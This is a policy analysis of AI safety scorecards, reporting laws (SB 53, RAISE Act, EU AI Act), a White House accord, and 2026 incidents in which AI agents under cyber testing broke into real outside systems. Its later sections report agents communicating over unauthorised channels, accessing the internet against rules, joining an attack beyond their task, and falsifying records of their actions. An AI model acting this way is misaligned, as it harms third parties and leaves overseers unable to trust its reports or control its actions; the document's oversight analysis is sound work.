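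This is the most serious of the three lapses because xAI removed a limit after its model had crossed it. Google's delay kept outsiders waiting three weeks, and OpenAI could technically still meet its original pledge, which runs until July 2027. Two other Seoul signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, did worse than xAI on the basic promise because they have not published a framework.

### What the scores leave out

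The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but discloses little about them. For example, it does not grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

Companies sometimes earn credit just for saying the right thing. The institute gave Mistral and Z.ai some credit for signing safety commitments, although they had not published the framework they promised in Seoul. At the end of the year in which OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for advancing safety research. They also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, though they noted that its encrypted messaging prevents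 the detection of child exploitation. But one of the institute's reviewers marked Meta down for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet the grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers liked the framework's level of detail and its provisions for external review, though one also thought that dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Averaging these judgements hides the change that many people cared about most. Scorecards would be more useful if they listed withdrawn promises separately, with dates, so that other improvements could not cancel them out.

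Conversely, a company may lose marks for being open. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external tests relate to internal deployment. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after broad internal use had begun. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. The recommendation is sound, but a rival that tested just as late without disclosing it would not have received it.

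Companies don't always face this penalty. OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, and reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The transparency index avoids most of the problem by giving points for disclosure, whatever its content. Its scores therefore show only whether outsiders have something to examine, not whether a company is safe.

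Scorecards also go out of date quickly. The evaluation of framework texts scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced before the researchers finished writing up their results. Wang and colleagues published their study in August 2025, more than two years after the first companies signed. The Safety Index appeared about a month after its evidence cutoff, which is fast for a comparison of nine companies, but it still missed Anthropic's August Risk Report and everything METR found in the autumn.

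### Whether a low score changes a company's behaviour

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its index will create "reputational pressure" on companies. The best evidence that scoring can lead companies to disclose more comes from Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored ten companies from public material in 2023, and the top scores were only 47 to 54. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information in response, and the average score rose. The average was lower in 2025, which suggests that companies had not formed a lasting habit of disclosure, although changes to the index make it hard to be sure.

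Since December 2025 the evidence from the Safety Index has been mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and improved its framework, but it may have been preparing for approaching American and European legal deadlines. Z.ai had indicated in the previous edition that it was working on a plan for existential risk, but by July it still had no framework and still got an F for existential safety. If low scores had a strong effect, xAI should have been among the first to improve, but its overall score fell by almost half, and for the first time it did not answer the survey.

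The Future of Life Institute also gives each company a list of improvements it considers relatively easy. For example, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. These lists could provide a better test of whether scores matter. If companies adopt the listed changes sooner than equally easy changes that nobody asked for, the index probably had some influence.

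A scorecard may also work by helping people who already have leverage. Wang and colleagues cite research on an index of telecommunications and technology companies, which found that campaigners could use the results because they were easy to understand and newsworthy. Customers may have even more influence. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell to other businesses are considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers, and scored about five times as many points on how they build their models. Business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers, so a large buyer that required a minimum score could probably get xAI to disclose more than another failing grade would.

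## Reporting duties in law, and the White House accord

xAI's falling grades cost it nothing directly, because the people who grade AI companies can't fine them. California and the European Union can now fine developers over some of the same disclosures, and New York will be able to from January 2027. Meanwhile, six companies have signed White House commitments that have deadlines but no penalties.

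### What the three sets of rules require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. New York eventually followed it closely. The state's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

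An amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and aligned most of the text with California's. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

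The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but it has separate duties for general-purpose models. The Act states those duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes in detail how companies can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other means, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

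| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same companies, with the same revenue threshold | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the Act presumes that the strictest duties apply above 10^25 operations |
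| What the company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of its framework and model reports where these help manage the risk |
| What goes only to officials | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Similar reports, plus a disclosure filing | The full framework, a Model Report for each model, and incident reports |
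| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Internal deployment | The framework must cover it; summaries go to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Similar | The Model Report describes use in building and testing other models; purely internal models may fall outside the Act |
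| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | No special protection; general state law applies | The EU's whistleblower directive applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |

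European penalties are much larger than California's. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while the maximum in California would be $1 million for a single violation. The European Commission also has more power to check on companies. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to take the model off the market. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no comparable power to inspect models.

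However, the European Code often requires companies to publish only a summary of their framework, while in California the public can read the whole framework, minus any redactions. California's approach is more useful to journalists and researchers, while the European one suits a regulator with enough expert staff to use what it receives.

California's incident rule is also narrow, generally covering only incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The rule's narrowness mattered a good deal in 2026, because a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

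The special whistleblower protection is similarly narrow, covering only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovered a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) mostly makes companies keep promises they write themselves. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The law works in four steps.

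1. A large developer writes a framework that covers a list of subjects, such as how it sets danger thresholds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from internal use.
2. It publishes the framework and follows it. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the document.
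3. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about whether it is following the framework.
4. If it breaks any of these rules, the state's attorney general can sue it.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier, writes in its framework that "an outside laboratory will test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release." It then releases a model in May, but the laboratory doesn't test it until June. Before SB 53, Larkfield would have faced only brief embarrassment. Now the attorney general could prove a violation by showing that the release came before the test, without having to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

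But Larkfield could have written that it would "consider outside testing where appropriate", a promise that would be almost impossible to break. Vague promises create very little legal risk compared with precise ones, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. Under SB 53, a careful lawyer would recommend edits like xAI's replacement of "would" with "may" and Google DeepMind's removal of a numerical threshold. Both companies made these edits before the law took effect, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

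A company can also loosen its framework later. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Larkfield could drop the testing promise on 1 May, release the model on 2 May, and publish the change and its justification on 30 May. A court would have to decide whether the old promise still bound the company on 2 May. A rule that changes take effect only 30 days after publication would remove that doubt and give outsiders time to object before a release.

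The law also does not require a company to put all its promises in one document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This sensibly separates legal duties from ambitions, but it also means that breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

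The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear. A case over Anthropic's August Risk Report would probably be difficult, even though METR thinks the report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and Anthropic thought its internal estimate of the speed-up was more likely too high than too low. A prosecutor would also have to show that the pace of research is a matter of catastrophic risk. The ban is better suited to outright lies than to true statements that mislead readers.

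### The first complaint under SB 53

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

Sam Altman had said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

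OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said that indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure it.

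Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the same documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure the new model fell short.

OpenAI may always have intended this reading. But publishing an interpretation on the day of release is a poor way to clarify a safety rule, because outsiders can't tell whether the company is explaining the rule or changing it. As the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI could have amended the text first if it thought the wording was unclear. The second half of OpenAI's defence is also hard for outsiders to assess, since it relies on expert judgements they haven't seen.

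The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced a penalty against any company under SB 53 since. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have announced a fine for a general-purpose model either, though it has had the power to impose one for only four months, and an investigation can take much longer. Outsiders can't tell whether California reviewed the complaint and rejected it or never reviewed it. A short public decision would help even if it cleared OpenAI, because other developers would learn how the state interprets an ambiguous promise.

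Private citizens can't seek SB 53's penalties, but they can cite the law to support other claims. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a model's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs are suing under California's computer-fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI is still responsible even if the model acted autonomously. If that argument succeeds, it could matter more to a company's lawyers than a $1 million fine.

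### What companies should report about internal deployment

Neither California nor the EU specifies what a company must tell officials about its internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four groups.

- On capabilities, they want to know how the internal models relate to those on sale, how they score on a few public tests, and what share of the computing power for running models inside the company they use.
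- On usage, a company would say which tasks the models do, whether they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the system that trains its frontier models a human expert reviews.
- On safety, it would describe its monitoring and whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool the monitors.
- On governance, it would list forbidden uses, roughly how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves in a concerning way.

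The share of changes that people review may be the most useful item. Suppose Larkfield's agents make 2,000 changes to its training code in March, and experts review 800 of them (40%). In June the agents make 10,000 changes and experts review 1,000 (10%). Larkfield could truthfully announce that its experts were reviewing more changes than before, even though the number of unreviewed changes had risen from 1,200 to 9,000. A regulator told only that "human review remains in place" would not know about this increase.

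The test scores would probably be less useful. Charnock and colleagues suggest two public tests of programming and research skill, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but warn that the best models may be approaching the maximum scores on such tests. A company whose model scored 96% in one quarter and 97% in the next might have made a large advance that the test could no longer detect.

Charnock and colleagues also define internal deployment more broadly than most researchers, who use the term for models that only the developer can use. Their definition includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. This is a better definition for a reporting rule, because under the narrower one a company could give a handful of customers access to a model and stop reporting on its far more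 important internal uses.

Developers have good reasons to keep some of the answers private. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal use could reveal a new training run and push rivals to speed up their research. A detailed account of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers address most of these risks by publishing broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality. They admit that a regulator may still object to what it reads under any such arrangement, but raising objections is part of a regulator's job.

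New York could adopt much of this list without passing another law. DWT reports that the amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules. If the department specified what a report on internal use must include, companies would probably write one for New York and send much the same document to California.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four layers in the one-page document. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee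 to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | Whether an outsider could tell if a company missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
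| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

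The first four are firmer than most of the 2023 White House commitments because they involve a specific act by a set date. But hiring an auditor only starts an audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December for a narrow check of one control, receive the results in 2028, and still meet its commitment.

The board committee is an even weaker commitment, because the companies only "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

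The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found that the accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The government still has informal leverage because several signatories sell to it, but it doesn't have to use that leverage. Falsely claiming compliance would be riskier for a company than missing a deadline. A company that announced an audit it had never commissioned could face action for deceiving consumers or investors, and possibly under SB 53 if the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

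The accord could also gain some legal force through California's SB 53. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates national standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the companies agreed on a serious standard for audits and wrote it into their frameworks, California could enforce it. But they could also agree on a weak standard and cite it as the consensus.

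Trump argued against outside inspection in general, telling reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models. His argument is hard to reconcile with an agreement that calls for outside auditors. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that a small team can learn a lot in a short time, although its members already knew the field well and the company chose to cooperate.

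Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalising self-regulation but notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as closer to a final step. The accord will probably change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety teams and outside reviewers. Companies such as Meta and SpaceX, which have published less about their safety practices, would have to do more to meet it, so their choice of auditors will better show whether it has any effect.

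An older federal arrangement shows what can go wrong when officials get information and the public doesn't. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process that gives the government up to a month before release to examine the most advanced models for national security risks, according to Newsday (2026). The framework for these reviews was still secret in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sent a coalition letter asking Trump to publish it (ARI, 2026). Secrecy is much easier to justify for the results of a weapons test than for the rules for conducting it, and without the rules outsiders can't judge what it means that a model went through the process.

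### Proposals to make tracking compulsory

None of these rules requires a company to report how far AI has automated its research. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track this. In November, Amodei went further and proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits of models, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He said Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily.

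A speed limit would be much harder to write than a reporting duty. Suppose Congress banned any developer from progressing at more than twice its former pace. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times its former pace, which would be legal, but reasonable changes to the method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the same company could be far below the limit or far above it. The law would have to specify the tests, the baseline period and who does the calculation, and someone would have to update the tests as models reached the top scores.

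Congress could impose a reporting duty without first choosing a single correct measure. It could require every large developer to publish several measures each quarter, using common definitions, and let evaluators argue about what they imply. After a year or two, legislators would know which measures were stable enough to base a limit on, but that may be too long at the pace METR measured.

Rules could also target things that are easier to measure, such as computing power. A cap on the computing power that AI agents may use for research without human approval would be harder to dispute than a cap on "acceleration". But a company could stay under the cap and still accelerate if it found a way to get much more out of the same chips.

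Congress is not close to passing any of this. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. *The Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, is a discussion draft. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement "elusive" and said technological progress had made the House's earlier recommendations obsolete. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

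### Objections to reporting laws

Cost is the weakest of the usual objections, at least to existing laws. Suppose compliance took 20 people and cost $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, which is noticeable, but only 0.02% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Smaller developers are exempt from most of the duties. The objection would be stronger against rules that applied to every start-up, or against placing permanent teams of outside evaluators at companies with only a few hundred employees.

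The worry about trade secrets and security is more serious, and SB 53 deals with it fairly well. A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The public still can't see what was removed, much as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Under SB 53, though, a company would break the law by destroying the full version during that time, so a later investigation could find out whether the redactions were honest.

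California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined summaries, starting in 2027. These won't show how many incidents each company reported. This protection should encourage more companies to report candidly, but it also prevents customers and investors from using the reports to identify the safer company.

The most powerful objection in practice is that states shouldn't regulate frontier AI at all. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the order, he objects to "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need to win in court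 or persuade Congress to preempt, or override, the state laws.

A single national rule would be better than fifty different ones if it were at least as strict as the best of them. But the two frontier laws differ little, because New York copied most of California's text. SB 53 also allows California to accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, which would spare companies from reporting twice, but no such rule exists. If the states lost their laws now, American developers would be left with only the accord, whatever they chose to publish, the EU's rules, and general laws such as those on fraud.

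Critics on the other side think the state laws are too weak to deserve such a strong defense. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little, since a company can adopt almost any plan it likes as long as it is honest about the plan and follows it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger.

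Johnston is right that SB 53 sets a low floor, but the law is still useful. Because of it, the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had broken the law rather than whether it had disappointed people, and the company had to defend its reading of a specific sentence. The easiest improvement would be to require more precise frameworks, with measurable thresholds, a named person who decides whether a model has crossed them, and a waiting period before any change takes effect. Companies would still write most of their own rules, but it would be harder for them to write rules too vague to break.

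## When outsiders learned of the 2026 security incidents

California's incident rule was too narrow to guarantee that the public would hear about the main incidents of 2026. Between January and July, AI models got into the real computer systems of outside organisations, apparently without injuring anyone. Most of the models were being tested for hacking ability and were supposed to attack only simulated targets. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got into those of other organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that models it was testing had targeted real people and organisations, though without success.

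### Dates and delays

The fullest timeline is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. Anthropic dated its first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Google's dates are vaguer. The breaches happened in May and Google learned of them at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, and Meta told Fortune (2026) it would publish a full retrospective. All dates below are in 2026.

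| Incident | When it happened | When the tester or developer noticed | When the affected party heard | When the public heard, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July for two organisations; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
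| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, from the press |
| Google, three breaches | May | End of July | Unknown | 18 September, from the press |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August, from AISI |

Where only a month is known, the delays below are ranges, in days.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling the affected party | From discovery to the public | From event to the public |
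|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 (victim), 10 (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | 85–114 | 3 | 6 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic, fourth | 182–242 | Unknown | 9–39 | 221–251 |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | About 61–91 | Unknown | About 49 | 110–140 |
| AISI | 0–3 | 7 at most | 7 | 7–10 |

For Anthropic and Google, most of the delay came before anyone had noticed the incidents. A law with a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten that part of the delay. Better monitoring would, and AISI's response is evidence of this. Its security team spotted unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI conceded that this was general network monitoring, and that a system built to watch the tests as they ran could have caught the behaviour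 sooner.

### What OpenAI had seen before July

The nine days in OpenAI's row depend on a generous definition of when the company noticed. Around 26 May, about 46 days before the first breach of Hugging Face, an internal team saw agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and accessing the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were doing the same, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

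OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to the July outage did not know about the agents' communication or understand its significance. That is believable in a large company, but it means the information did not reach the people who could have used it. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, had it been running on these tests.

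Outsiders learned all this late. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first post on the incident, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The post did not mention the May sightings or the June alert. OpenAI staff described the May activity at a security conference on 5 August, and the company disclosed the decision not to stop the June test on 26 August. Five weeks is not long for such a complicated investigation, but during that time a reader of the first post would have thought that OpenAI had caught the problem about a week after it began.

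### Who spoke first

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared evidence and realised they might be investigating the same event.

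OpenAI's announcement led to other discoveries. Anthropic started searching its own test records two days later and had found three incidents by the following day. On 27 July it told Irregular, the outside firm that had run those tests. Within days, Google learned about its own breaches, which had also happened in tests run by Irregular. Irregular probably checked its other clients' tests after hearing from Anthropic. This sequence is the best evidence from 2026 that one company's voluntary disclosure can improve scrutiny of others. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its records.

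Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the intrusion, so they could not have reported it on their own.

Meta and Google spoke about their incidents only after journalists had the story. The Information broke the Meta story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The Wall Street Journal broke the Google story, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a similar lapse.

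Google said it withheld the incidents because its model had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion after working out that the target was real. If so, the model behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which carried on, and Google withheld fairly good news about its model along with the bad news about its testing. By early August, three other developers had already published similar failures. Anyone trying to work out how common the problem was needed Google's cases too, so Google's reason would make sense only if the sole purpose of disclosure were to compensate victims.

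Outsiders revealed some of OpenAI's other incidents. Simon Willison's running record of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), includes an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The attack took place in May, and outside researchers revealed it in September. Some of the same researchers had found OpenAI agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and reported in October that OpenAI's agents had been active there too. The edits appear to have begun on 12 May, almost five months before the report.

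The researchers could find these cases because the agents left traces in public places. They could not have found a similar episode inside a private company's network, so the number of incidents that outsiders uncovered is probably a poor guide to the total.

### Whether earlier documents gave any warning

A careful reader in June 2026 could have known that such an attack was technically possible, because AISI's published tests had shown that leading models could sustain long, complicated hacking operations. The documents were much less helpful for judging whether a model would attack a real target without being told to.

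Anthropic wrote in September that it had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier system cards. The closest example it gave was from the card for Mythos Preview, a model that had taken "reckless actions, such as using low-level process access to search for user credentials". A reader of that card might have expected the next model to cause trouble on the computer where it was working, but would have had little reason to expect it to break into another company. Anthropic did not expect this either, and admitted that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

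Roadmaps gave outsiders no better warning. OpenAI's gave dates for what its models would be able to do, which doesn't help anyone predict whether a test environment will contain them. Anthropic's safety roadmap was a little more useful. It listed monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company as a goal for January 2027, so an attentive reader could infer that this monitoring was still incomplete. But Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that an outside firm had built. Anthropic and the firm both wrongly believed those environments had no internet connection, so Anthropic could not have disclosed the fault in its roadmap.

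The January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real outside systems, shows a related weakness in risk assessments. In February Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and METR reviewed it. Neither knew about the break-in. Their conclusion that the risk was very low may still have been right, but they reached it without what was probably the most relevant piece of evidence Anthropic had.

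AISI, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour, wrote that it "did not anticipate" the severity, so it would be unfair to expect much more of ordinary readers. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, a risk it had accepted with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

### A fast account and a better one

Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, and its first explanation was partly wrong. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because the models had written that they believed everything around them was simulated. In September, after more thorough analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong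 claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

The first account was the more flattering one, and most news coverage used it. That is a reason to distrust a company's early interpretation, but not a reason to wait for a perfect one, because the affected organisations needed to know at once. A sensible rule would require companies to report dates, targets and damage within days, and to explain why the model did it in a later report.

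Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction and including numbers in it. In a simulated version of the most worrying case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how far those results apply to real situations, but outsiders can at least ask about the figure when the next model comes out.

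Anthropic's other measures are harder to check from outside. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and later described tighter monitoring, more secure test environments and new requirements for outside testing firms, partly in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### What METR could establish in six days

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. On 29 July it agreed terms with METR. That evening, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research began work at OpenAI's offices. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) four weeks later. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice, for six days in total.

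| What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged | The ability to run the main model involved |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own report before publication |
| About $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for analysis | Any say over the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July |

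With this they established that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

The investigators' persistence improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a more or less comprehensive set of 1,196 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their data. They estimated that they had just over 90% of the relevant activity on the main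 channel.

The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of them. Redwood Research and METR acknowledged that the model had made errors in its analysis and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR said the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report noted.

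The scope of METR's agreement with OpenAI limited what outsiders could learn about timing more than the redactions did. The agreement excluded the events of May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and response. METR therefore couldn't say whether OpenAI should have caught the problem in May or June, and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of when it noticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a broader kind of investigation that METR had proposed, in which outside experts could run the models and study their training data. Anthropic's agreement with METR for Anthropic's own incidents looks closer to that proposal. It runs for an initial eight weeks, includes records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

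### OpenAI's pause and where the chips went

OpenAI described its main response on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

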